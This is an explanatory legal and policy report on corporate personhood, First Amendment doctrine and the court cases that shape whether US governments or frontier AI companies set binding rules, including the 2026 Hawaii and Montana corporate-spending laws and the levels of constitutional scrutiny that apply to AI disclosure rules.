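# Corporate Power, the Courts and Who Sets Binding Rules for Frontier AI in the United States

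## What corporate personhood is, and who can make a binding rule

American law treats a corporation as a person separate from the people who own and run it. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it holds some constitutional rights. Courts have added to those rights over two centuries. They have also narrowed what federal agencies may do without clear permission from Congress. Both developments affect frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. A small number of companies build these models, and a government that wants to regulate how the companies test, release or sell them needs rules that survive in court. It is still unsettled in the United States whether governments or the companies will set the rules that matter.

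### The corporation as a separate entity

In ancient Rome, business partners owned the partnership's property personally, so the whole partnership had to reorganize if one partner died or became insolvent. Under Roman law, a *societas publicanorum* avoided this problem by holding property and making contracts in its own name while investors came and went. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations*, a law review article, treats it as the earliest prototype of the corporation. In the article's modern example, a customer who slips and falls in a Starbucks can sue the company but not its shareholders.

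*Reconceiving Corporate Personhood* (Pollman 2010) defines limited liability as the protection that keeps shareholders from losing more than they paid for their shares. If a court ordered an AI developer to pay damages larger than everything the company owned, an investor who had paid $1,000 for shares would lose that $1,000, but the injured people would ordinarily have no claim on the investor for the unpaid damages.

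A government, nearly always a state, creates a corporation by granting it a charter. Legislatures once used charters to control companies closely. Before the 1850s they typically granted charters one at a time, mostly for projects of public use such as bridges and ferries. According to Pollman, there were around 300 corporations at the end of the eighteenth century. States limited how many shareholders a company could have, how much capital it could raise and how long it could exist, and each charter confined the company to a stated purpose. Anything a company did outside its charter was *ultra vires*, beyond its powers, and carried legal consequences. Incorporation has since become an administrative formality.

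Two states are now trying to revive the older kind of control. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), which the governor signed on May 14, calls incorporation a privilege that the state may redefine or withdraw. It lists limited liability among the benefits that exist only because the state grants them. From July 1, 2027, it removes corporations' power to spend on elections and ballot measures. The act also covers companies from other states that do business in Hawaii, and the whole act lapses if a final judgment narrows that provision. Montana voters approved a similar ban, Initiative 194, by 65 percent to 34 on November 3, 2026. Opponents sued that night, before the Associated Press called the result, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026).

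Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose white paper helped inspire the Montana measure, argues that no Supreme Court decision requires a state to give corporations the power to spend on politics. He says the question is new to the courts. The plaintiffs call the measure a ban on organizations' speech, and they rely on the First Amendment and *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that struck down limits on corporate election spending. Critics quoted in Osmonbekov's *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (2026) expect the Supreme Court to reject the states' theory. The theory's weak point is its breadth. A state that may withhold the power to spend on elections could, by the same reasoning, withhold the power to publish a newspaper. Both measures avoid that conflict by exempting news organizations, but the exemption does not answer the objection.

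### What people mean by corporate personhood

Much of the dispute over corporate personhood comes from treating different ideas as one. In an essay for ProMarket, Pollman distinguishes three legal ideas. The oldest is simply the capacity to own property, make contracts and sue, without which a corporation would be of little use.

When Congress writes "person" or "personal" into a law without saying whether the word covers companies, courts have to decide, and they have decided both ways. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T* that a company has no "personal privacy" under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, but it held in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* that a business corporation can exercise religion under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act.

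The Constitution never mentions corporations, so the courts have decided one right at a time which constitutional rights they have. Companies are protected against unreasonable searches but have no right against self-incrimination, as Benac (2014) notes in *The 'corporations are people' doctrine is a real legal concept*. Constitutional rights are distinct from legal capacity, though the two developed together. Pollman (2021) argues in *Corporate Personhood and Limited Sovereignty* that the nineteenth-century Court reinforced the corporation's separateness by recognizing it as a holder of rights.

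Pollman's 2010 article argues that personhood makes it possible for a corporation to hold rights but does not by itself entitle it to any, so a court should ask whether giving the corporation a particular right serves that right's purpose. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* finds that in most of the cases that expanded corporate rights, the Supreme Court protected the company for the sake of the people behind it. In the few cases where the Court treated the corporation as a person separate from those people, it usually gave the company fewer rights than a human being has.

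Few lawyers on either side make the separate moral claim that a company is like a human being or deserves the same regard. Mitt Romney drew mockery in the 2012 presidential campaign for telling a protester that corporations are people, although he meant that taxes on companies fall on human beings. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority in *Hobby Lobby*, called personhood a legal fiction whose purpose is to protect humans. The attorney Burt Neuborne, who had written a brief for the other side, told Benac that corporations have no more rights than robots or trees. He also warned that if courts merge a company with its owners for religious purposes, creditors may ask them to do the same for debts, which would put limited liability at risk.

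Corporate personhood is the legal treatment of a corporation as a person that can own property, make contracts, sue, be sued and hold some constitutional rights. The companies that build frontier AI are already legal persons in this sense. Whether an AI system could ever become a legal person is a separate question, which the former federal judge Katherine Forrest discusses in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024). She observes that American law has never had a single definition of "person".

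### Who can make a binding rule

A rule is binding if someone has the power to impose a penalty or loss on those who break it. Criminal statutes are binding, and so are a chatbot's terms of use, since the company can close the account of a user who breaks them. A promise is not binding if its maker can drop it without penalty or loss. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test their models and limit severe risks. These frameworks bind a developer only where a statute, a contract or a court imposes a penalty or loss for ignoring them.

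Congress can pass statutes on AI and can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. The President directs the executive branch. Federal agencies write regulations, grant or refuse licenses and bring enforcement cases, all within the powers Congress has given them. As customers, they can write conditions into their purchase contracts. States have a general power to legislate for the people and businesses inside their borders, and they do not need Congress's permission to pass an AI law.

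Courts also make rules, less visibly, by deciding who pays for harm. On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss claims of wrongful death and product liability, among others, against the developers of Character.AI, an app in which users talk with AI characters. The developers had argued that the First Amendment barred the claims, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) recounts. The ruling did not decide whether anyone was at fault, but it gives other developers a reason to change their products, because they can no longer count on a free speech defense to end a lawsuit early.

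A judge can also give a company a direct order. In April 2026 Harold Kahn of the California Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a hearing on May 6. The man's former girlfriend had told the court that he would use the account to plan threats and violence. Kahn also ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

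OpenAI had suspended the account on April 8, the day before she sued. A company that controls access to a model can write its own conditions and cut off anyone who breaks them, without a statute or a hearing. Losing access may hurt a business that depends on the model more than a modest fine would. Developers can also use contracts to bind large customers, including government departments, for example by selling a model on condition that the buyer not use it for certain purposes. These private rules depend on public ones, because a party that wants damages for a broken contract has to ask a court for them.

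### Whom the Constitution restrains

OpenAI's suspension and Judge Kahn's order had the same effect on the man's account, but constitutional law treats them differently because, with few exceptions, the Constitution restrains only governments. Writing in Reason (2026), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh saw no First Amendment problem in OpenAI choosing to cut off a user, but thought a court order requiring the company to do so would implicate the amendment.

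In *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a private nonprofit was not a state actor when it ran the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system. New York City had designated the nonprofit to run them. Two producers sued under the First Amendment after the nonprofit aired their film criticizing it and later suspended them from its services. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that a private body counts as a state actor only in limited circumstances, such as when it performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed. Providing a place for other people's speech does not qualify, because private businesses do it too, as when grocery stores put up bulletin boards and comedy clubs hold open mic nights. The city's choice of the nonprofit and the state's heavy regulation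 of it did not change the result. A government license, contract or monopoly does not turn a private company into a state actor. By that reasoning, a frontier developer with a federal license would still be a private party in its dealings with users.

Lower courts have applied the rule to the largest internet companies. In Justia's summary of *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020), a federal appeals court held that YouTube is a private forum even though it is so widely used, so a video maker could not use the First Amendment against it. Donald Trump lost a similar suit over his permanent ban from Twitter. WHYY's *Judge rejects Trump lawsuit challenging ban from Twitter* reports that Trump argued the company had acted for Democrats in Congress, but the judge found that his complaint did not show this. The argument could succeed on stronger facts, because the First Amendment bars officials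 from coercing a company into silencing someone.

An AI company can invoke the Constitution against a state that regulates it, but a user whom the company bans generally has no constitutional claim against the company. The majority in *Halleck* noted, however, that the nonprofit still had to obey state law and its contracts, and could face liability for breaking them. A legislature can therefore give users protections by statute that the Constitution does not, as long as the statute respects the company's own constitutional rights.

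### How a challenge to a law proceeds

A company that objects to a new law usually sues in federal court before the law takes effect. The plaintiff must first have standing, which means a concrete injury that the law causes and a ruling could cure. One plaintiff in the Montana case is the Montana Republican Party, which is not a corporation and is not subject to the ban. The party claims an injury because it often benefits from corporations' independent spending, as Winger (2026) explains in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*. An AI developer that must spend money to comply with a state law can show standing more easily.

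A state normally defends its own law, but Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, who is a defendant in the suit, has said that his office will not defend the measure (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*).

Because a full case can take years, the plaintiff often asks at once for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while the lawsuit continues. (Judge Kahn's order was a temporary restraining order, a quicker and shorter measure that holds things in place until a judge can consider an injunction.) According to Justia's summary of *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a court weighs four factors:

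1. whether the plaintiff is likely to win the case in the end;
2. whether the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. whether the balance of hardships between the parties favors the plaintiff;
4. whether an injunction serves the public interest.

In *Winter*, a case about the Navy's use of sonar in training, the Supreme Court tightened the test for preliminary injunctions. Akin Gump's *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008) explains that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible, and that the public interest may outweigh even likely harm. In speech cases, the first factor, likelihood of success on the merits, tends to decide whether an injunction is granted, because courts generally treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable.

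A preliminary injunction rests on a prediction about the merits, and the judge may later rule the other way. Meanwhile, either side can ask the court to end the case early. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the case survives, the parties present evidence and the judge rules on the merits. In a constitutional case, that ruling depends largely on the level of scrutiny, which is how strong a justification the court demands from the government.

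The loser can appeal, normally to a panel of three judges, and whoever loses there can ask the full appeals court to rehear the case, though such rehearings are rare. The last step is the Supreme Court, which chooses its cases and often picks questions on which the appeals courts disagree. In *Halleck*, a trial judge dismissed the First Amendment claim, a divided panel revived it, and the Supreme Court threw it out again, without a rehearing by the full appeals court. A headline about a company "winning" against an AI law may refer to any of these stages. An early victory is worth much less than a final one, but it can still matter a great deal because a year's delay is a long time in frontier AI.

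### How much the courts could explain

Two claims about the courts and corporate power are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that judges have made companies too powerful to govern, by giving them constitutional rights to use against legislatures and by taking discretion away from agencies. If that were right, few rules would burden frontier developers, and courts would strike down most of those that developers challenged. The weak claim is that courts shape which rules survive. For example, a court might strike down a state law that dictates what a company must say but uphold one that makes the company pay for the harm it does. Statutes that stay in force despite large developers' opposition are evidence against the strong claim. A court striking down a law does not establish the strong claim, because the legislature can often pass a narrower one.

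This report draws on court doctrine, statistics on who wins in court, studies of political spending, lawsuits over AI laws, two clashes in 2026 between the federal executive and an AI company, the rules now in force, and forecasts. Each kind of evidence is useful for different questions. A legislature can use doctrine, for instance, to judge what kind of AI law is likely to survive in court, but not to predict whether such a law will pass.

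## How the Supreme Court gave corporations constitutional rights

The Supreme Court began extending constitutional rights to corporations in 1809, and the justices gave different reasons in different cases. Anyone who wants to cut back these rights has to know which reasons the Court relied on, because rejecting any other reason would change little.

Judges and scholars have offered three main theories of why a corporation has any rights. The first is that a corporation is a creature of the state and holds only what the state chose to give it. The second is that it is an association of people who keep their own rights when they act together. The third is that it is a real entity separate from its members, much as a university remains the same university after all its students and teachers have changed. Suppose a state forbade AI companies to criticize a pending AI bill. Under the creature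 theory, the state could argue that it had never given companies the power to campaign. Under the association theory, the ban would silence the shareholders, and under the real-entity theory, the company could object on its own behalf. Pollman observes in the ProMarket essay that all three ideas appear in the Court's opinions but have never given judges a consistent way to decide which rights a corporation has.

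### Courts, charters and taxes

The first major case was about access to the federal courts. Georgia taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States, which Congress had chartered. The bank refused to pay, and state officials seized the money. The bank then sued them in federal court under a constitutional provision for suits between citizens of different states. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), Chief Justice John Marshall explained that the provision addressed the fear that a state's courts might favor its own people. He accepted that a corporation is not a citizen, but allowed the suit because the people who made up the bank were citizens of Pennsylvania and had as much reason to fear a Georgia court as any other outsiders.

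The rule made it hard for companies with many shareholders to use federal court, because a single shareholder from the same state as the opposing party could keep the company out. In *Louisville, Cincinnati & Charleston Railroad v. Letson* (1844), the Court began treating a corporation as a citizen of the state that chartered it, but only for deciding whether federal courts could hear its cases.

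The British crown granted a charter to the trustees of Dartmouth College in 1769. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature rewrote the charter without the trustees' consent, enlarging their board and placing a second board above it. The trustees sued William Woodward, a college officer who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal. The Supreme Court ruled for the trustees in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), holding that the charter was a contract, and the Constitution forbids states to pass laws impairing contracts.

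Marshall's opinion in that case includes the most quoted statement of the creature theory. A corporation, he wrote, is "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law," and it has only the properties that its charter confers. According to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021), a law review article, earlier scholars concentrated on these two sentences of the opinion. They are odd sentences for opponents of corporate rights to rely on, since the corporation won the case. Marshall also considered the people behind the college, reasoning that the trustees represented donors who could no longer defend their own gifts.

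Justice Joseph Story's concurring opinion mattered more in the long run. He wrote that a legislature, when granting a charter, could reserve the power to change it later. States soon wrote such reservations into their charters and corporation laws, so the Court's decision now restrains them very little. Hawaii and Montana rely on that reserved power today.

The Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868 to protect people freed from slavery, forbids a state to deny any person the equal protection of the laws. California let individuals, but not railroads, subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their property. The Southern Pacific refused to pay and argued that it was a person whom the state had treated unequally. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* (1886), the Court ruled for the railroad on a narrower point. A state board had included the value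 of fences along the track, which it had no authority to assess, and nobody could separate the tax on the fences from the rest of the bill.

The published report nonetheless opens with a summary, or headnote, stating that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. The Court's reporter writes the headnotes, which have no legal force. The reporter, Bancroft Davis, based this one on a remark Chief Justice Morrison Waite made before the argument began. Waite had told the lawyers that the justices did not wish to hear argument on whether the amendment covered these corporations, because they all agreed that it did. When Davis later wrote to check the wording, Waite replied that it was accurate in substance and let Davis decide whether to print the remark, since the Court had avoided the constitutional question in its decision.

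Reclaim Democracy's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (2012), from a group that campaigns against corporate personhood, stresses that the justices wrote no opinion on corporate personhood in the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's own 1888 report of another group of California railroad tax cases confirms this, describing the constitutional questions in *Santa Clara* as "argued (and not decided)." Still, the headnote reflected the justices' view. In *Pembina Mining v. Pennsylvania* (1888), Justice Stephen Field put the same rule into a majority opinion, reasoning that a corporation is merely an association of individuals. Later courts often cited *Santa Clara* for the rule, though they could have cited *Pembina*.

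### Incriminating records

A federal grand jury investigating tobacco companies ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of one of them, to testify and bring a large share of the company's papers. Hale refused. The Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, the Fifth Amendment right not to give evidence against oneself in a criminal case, and that an officer cannot claim the privilege on its behalf. Justice Henry Brown relied on the creature theory, reasoning that because the state creates a corporation, it keeps the right to inspect the books to find out whether the corporation has exceeded its powers.

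In the same opinion, Brown held that the Fourth Amendment protects corporations against unreasonable searches, and that this order had demanded far too much. Here he relied on the association theory, describing a corporation as "but an association of individuals under an assumed name," though he had used the creature theory to refuse the other right. Justice John Marshall Harlan disagreed that corporations had this right, because the Fourth Amendment secures a right of "the people," which in his view did not include corporations.

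Because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, an AI developer cannot withhold internal test results from a grand jury on the ground that they show it broke the law. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court went further and required the president of two small companies to hand over their records even though the act of producing them might incriminate him personally.

### Speech and elections

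For much of the twentieth century, corporations had a stronger claim to protection for their property than for personal liberties. Newspapers were an early exception. In *Grosjean v. American Press Company* (1936), the Court protected corporate publishers by striking down a Louisiana tax that Senator Huey Long's allies had aimed at the larger papers, most of which opposed him.

The decisive case for ordinary businesses came from Massachusetts, which barred them from spending money on referendums unless the result would materially affect their business. The statute specified that no referendum on taxing individuals would meet that test. The First National Bank of Boston and four other companies wanted to campaign against a graduated income tax. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the question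 was whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment protects, not whether corporations have First Amendment rights. He reasoned that debate on a public question informs voters whoever pays for it. Because this argument rests on the value of the speech to its audience, the Court did not need a theory of the corporation.

Justice William Rehnquist, one of the Court's most conservative members, based his dissent on the creature theory. He argued that a business corporation needs protection for its property to function, but does not need political speech to serve the purposes for which states create it. Justice Byron White, also dissenting, argued that a state may stop companies from using the economic advantages it gave them to gain political ones.

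White's argument prevailed for a time. Michigan barred corporations from using their general funds to support or oppose candidates, although they could set up a separate political fund and ask certain people connected with the corporation to contribute. The state's Chamber of Commerce, a nonprofit with mostly business members, wanted to buy a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), six justices upheld the law. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the corporate form helps companies build up great wealth that has little to do with public support for their political ideas, and that the state could prevent this wealth from distorting elections. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that a state may not require corporations to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for the advantages of incorporation.

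Twenty years later, Scalia's side had the majority. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to distribute it by video on demand during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds to pay for such broadcasts shortly before an election. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Court struck down that ban and the wider ban on their independent election spending, and overruled *Austin*. The federal district court in Hawaii, applying the decision in a later campaign finance case, summarized it as holding that no government interest is enough to justify suppressing corporations' independent speech.

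Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion reasoned that government may not restrict political speech on the ground that the speaker is a corporation, and that spending outside a candidate's control does not corrupt the candidate. Kennedy added that *Austin*'s reasoning would let Congress silence newspapers, since most of them belong to corporations too. The decision left in place the ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates, and eight of the nine justices upheld the law's disclosure requirements.

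Justice John Paul Stevens, in a dissent of about 90 pages joined by three colleagues, denied that the law had silenced anyone. Citizens United had a political action committee, a separate fund of voluntary contributions, with millions of dollars that it could lawfully have spent on the film. He also pointed out that the law often limits speech according to who is speaking, as it does for soldiers, students, prisoners and government employees. If identity never mattered, he argued, foreign companies would have the same right as domestic ones to spend money on American elections.

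Stevens's most searching argument concerns whose speech a company's advertisement is. Customers and most employees have no say in it. Shareholders may not know about it, and many hold their shares through pension or mutual funds. The executives who choose the message are spending other people's money. Stevens concluded that a ban on using a company's general funds for such advertisements leaves everyone in the company as free to speak as before. He also argued that the founders took it for granted that legislatures could regulate corporations closely, and that corruption does not require an explicit bargain, since a lawmaker can owe a favor to an independent spender without one.

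Scalia, in a concurring opinion, answered that the First Amendment protects speech without listing who may speak, and that a person's right to speak includes a right to speak together with others. *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) is good precedent for this. The Court let the civil rights organization, a nonprofit corporation, assert its members' right to keep their names from a hostile state. If the NAACP had lost its constitutional protection by incorporating, Alabama could have destroyed it.

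Scalia's reply is convincing for groups that people join to be heard, and Citizens United was such a group. It is much weaker for a large business whose investors bought shares to make money. But Stevens would have trouble drawing a line between the two, since a newspaper company is also a business with investors. He could answer that the Constitution protects the press separately, but then courts would have to decide which companies count as the press. The majority avoided these problems by protecting all corporations alike, although the case before it involved only a nonprofit.

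### Two cases about statutes

The two decisions on the word "person" in statutes often appear in lists of corporate rights, although neither interprets the Constitution. *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) began when AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission that it might have overcharged the government in a program for schools and libraries. A trade association representing some of AT&T's competitors requested the agency's files under the Freedom of Information Act. AT&T argued that the act's exemption for "personal privacy" protected it because the law defines "person" to include corporations. All eight participating justices disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts explained that "personal" does not simply mean "belonging to a person" in the legal sense, since nobody speaks of a company's personal life. An AI company therefore cannot use this exemption to keep documents about itself from the public,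 though a separate one covers trade secrets.

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a chain of craft stores objected to a federal rule requiring its employee health insurance to cover certain contraceptives, because the family that owned it believed some of them could end a human life. Five justices held that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act protected the company, and that the government could have provided the coverage in a way that burdened religion less. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that a church exists to serve people who share a faith, while a business hires and sells to people of every faith. She added that the family had chosen to create a legal entity separate from itself. Congress could reverse the result by amending the act, but it cannot reverse *Citizens United* by statute.

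### Would abolishing personhood work?

In *We the Corporations* (2018), Adam Winkler, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, finds that judges often expanded corporations' constitutional rights by basing them on the rights of their members, and tended to limit those rights when they treated the corporation as a legal person separate from its members. He argues that this is largely the reverse of the popular history. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* reports the same pattern.

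*Deveaux* fits this account very well, as does *Hobby Lobby*, where Justice Alito's majority opinion protected the company in order to protect its owners. Field's opinion in *Pembina* also fits, and *Hale* supports both halves of the argument. *Bellotti* does not fit, because Powell based his reasoning on the audience's interests rather than the shareholders', and much of *Citizens United* follows Powell. Winkler's argument also needs a qualification for the Fourteenth Amendment, whose text protects persons. A railroad had to count as a person to invoke the amendment in its own name, although, as Pollman argues, personhood was not sufficient.

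The proposal to abolish corporate personhood would probably leave *Citizens United* in place. If a constitutional amendment declared only that corporations are not persons, a company could no longer bring an equal protection claim in its own name. But the majority in *Citizens United* relied on the value of political speech and on the rights of people who associate, so a judge could still find that a ban on a company's speech violated the rights of its owners or its audience.

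Campaigners have therefore drafted broader amendments. The We the People Amendment, promoted by the group Move to Amend, would reserve all constitutional rights to natural persons and declare that spending money is not speech. It would overturn *Citizens United*, but it would also remove a newspaper company's own constitutional protection against censorship and allow a state to seize a company's property without owing it compensation under the Constitution.

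The Democracy for All Amendment is narrower. It would let Congress and the states limit election spending and set different limits for corporations than for people. An AI company could still argue that a law forcing it to publish a risk report violates its freedom of speech. In 2014 the Senate voted 54 to 42 to end debate on a version of this amendment, short of the 60 votes needed. The amendment would then have needed a two-thirds vote in both houses and ratification by three-quarters of the states.

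In the ProMarket essay, Pollman suggests changes that need no constitutional amendment. For example, corporate law could give shareholders a vote on political budgets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could require companies to disclose their political spending. These proposals address Stevens's question about whose speech this spending is, but they would not cap how much companies spend.

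### The charter strategy in Hawaii and Montana

The new laws in Hawaii and Montana try to get around *Citizens United* without amending the Constitution. State corporation laws usually give a company the same powers as an individual to carry out its business. Hawaii State Legislature's *SB2471* (2026) keeps that grant but excludes any power to engage in election or ballot-issue activity. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Transparent Election Initiative* (2025), an early Montana draft revoked every power the state had granted and then restored only those needed for business. The final text, in Montana Secretary of State's *The Montana Plan Act*, declares that charter privileges are conditional grants and not natural rights. Supporters conclude that the state is declining to create companies that can spend money on politics, rather than punishing speech.

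This argument has some historical support. Story's opinion in *Dartmouth College* and the reservations that followed it show that states may change the powers of existing corporations. One commentator in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* doubted that even the present Supreme Court would want to make corporate law a First Amendment subject.

The objections are stronger. The majority in *Citizens United* adopted a principle from Scalia's dissent in *Austin*, that a state may not require corporations to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for the advantages of corporate status. Tom Moore, the strategy's main architect, is right that the Court has never ruled on a law written in this form, but that principle nearly settles the question. Montana also lost a related case in 2012, *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock*, when the Supreme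 Court struck down the state's century-old ban on corporate election spending in a short unsigned opinion, without hearing argument.

The theory is weakest against companies from other states, which both measures also cover. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so Hawaii cannot say that it merely left a power out of the company's charter. It has to treat political silence as a condition of doing business in Hawaii. In *Terral v. Burke Construction* (1922), the Court held that a state may not revoke an out-of-state company's license because the company used its constitutional right to go to federal court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) emphasizes that the law covers organizations formed elsewhere, including the Chamber, and repeats Scalia's argument that Americans may speak together through organizations. Opposition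 extends beyond businesses and conservatives to many labor unions and free speech advocates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Political Dark Money Limits Clear Hurdles in Hawaii, Montana*.

Neither law had taken effect by early December 2026. In Hawaii, the Grassroot Institute, a think tank, sued on June 5, and the Chamber sued on September 24. Judge Leslie Kobayashi, who has both cases, heard arguments on October 13 on the institute's request for a preliminary injunction. She later cancelled a hearing on the Chamber's request, choosing to decide it on the written briefs. Both requests were still pending on November 13, according to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), published by an organization that supports the law. The state's attorney general, Anne Lopez, who has to defend the law, had criticized it on First Amendment grounds when it was a bill.

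Montana's measure took longer to reach voters. In January the state's supreme court blocked an earlier version, a proposed amendment to the state constitution (Mabie, 2026, *Montana Supreme Court upholds AG finding that ballot issue is legally insufficient*). The organizers rewrote it as an ordinary statute. Business groups challenged that version too, but the court unanimously dismissed their case, saying that it disfavors reviewing an initiative's constitutionality before the vote, according to News From The States. The measure takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court intervenes. The federal lawsuit against it is before Judge William Mercer. *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban* (O'Brien, 2026) reported on November 20 that the group that sponsored the measure had asked to defend it because the attorney general would not.

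If courts strike down the two laws, companies will keep their existing right. An AI developer may spend as much as it likes on advertisements against a senator who wants to regulate it, provided it does not coordinate with the senator's opponent. Court opinions cannot establish how many developers do this, whether the advertisements change votes, or how often legislators drop bills for fear of them. Answering these questions about power requires evidence about spending, elections and legislation.

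## How constitutional tests apply to disclosure, testing and licensing rules for AI

When a company challenges a law under the First Amendment, the outcome depends largely on how strict a test the court applies. In 2023 a trial judge applied a lenient test to California's reporting law for social media companies and refused to block it. In 2024 an appeals court applied a strict test and reversed. A state that wants AI developers to publish information, accept inspections or obtain licenses therefore needs to know which test each rule will face.

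### The tests

Strict scrutiny applies to content-based laws, which regulate speech because of its subject or message. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. That usually means showing that no less restrictive law would work as well, and governments rarely succeed. A law forbidding chatbots to discuss abortion would face strict scrutiny. A law forbidding them only to defend abortion would be even less likely to survive, because it favors one opinion over another, which courts call viewpoint discrimination.

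Rules about product design can also count as content-based. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California requirement that minors' social media accounts hide like counts by default. It found that California had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, and for eight other western states.

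Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night. The government must show that the law advances an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, but it does not have to choose the least restrictive option. Laws that do not regulate speech need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, so a state can require fire sprinklers in a data center without triggering First Amendment scrutiny.

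Commercial speech, which mainly means advertising, has its own version of the intermediate test. New York barred electric utilities from advertising that promoted the use of electricity. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court asked four questions about the ban:

1. Does the speech concern lawful activity, without misleading people? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it.
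2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

New York had a substantial interest in saving energy, and the ban advanced it. But the ban also covered advertisements for devices that would have saved energy, so the state lost on the fourth question. The Court later relaxed that part of the test and now requires only a reasonable fit. An AI company that falsely advertised a model as never making mistakes would lose on the first question.

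The most lenient of the speech tests comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio disciplined Philip Zauderer, a lawyer, for advertising that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline, reasoning that an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts about its own services. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Most AI transparency laws would pass this test easily, so companies that challenge them argue that it does not apply.

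### How recent decisions moved the lines

Pharmacies used to sell records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Vermont barred the sale and use of these records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but allowed other uses, such as research. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Mei (2026) explains in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that the law burdened truthful information based on its content and who was using it. Companies can cite the decision to argue that restrictions on data are restrictions on speech. An AI developer could make this argument against a law that barred the sale of certain records for training models but allowed their sale for other purposes.

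*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*, narrowed *Zauderer*. California required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover this notice because it described the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also ruled against California's requirement that unlicensed centers disclose that they had no license. Although that disclosure was factual, the state had not shown that it addressed a real problem, and some places required it in as many as 13 languages. The majority added that it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

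*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) arose from Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. But the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. A company that asks a court to strike down a whole law on free speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Kagan also directed the lower courts to ask whether requiring platforms to explain their decisions to users unduly burdened expression, citing *Zauderer*.

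Governments won two major cases in 2025 because the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny. In *TikTok v. Garland*, all nine justices upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed the First Amendment applied but found the law content-neutral because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on some 170 million American users. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, six justices upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, reasoning that it burdened adults' speech only incidentally. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny. After these decisions, a state defending an AI law would emphasize a danger that does not depend on what a model tells people, such as theft of personal data.

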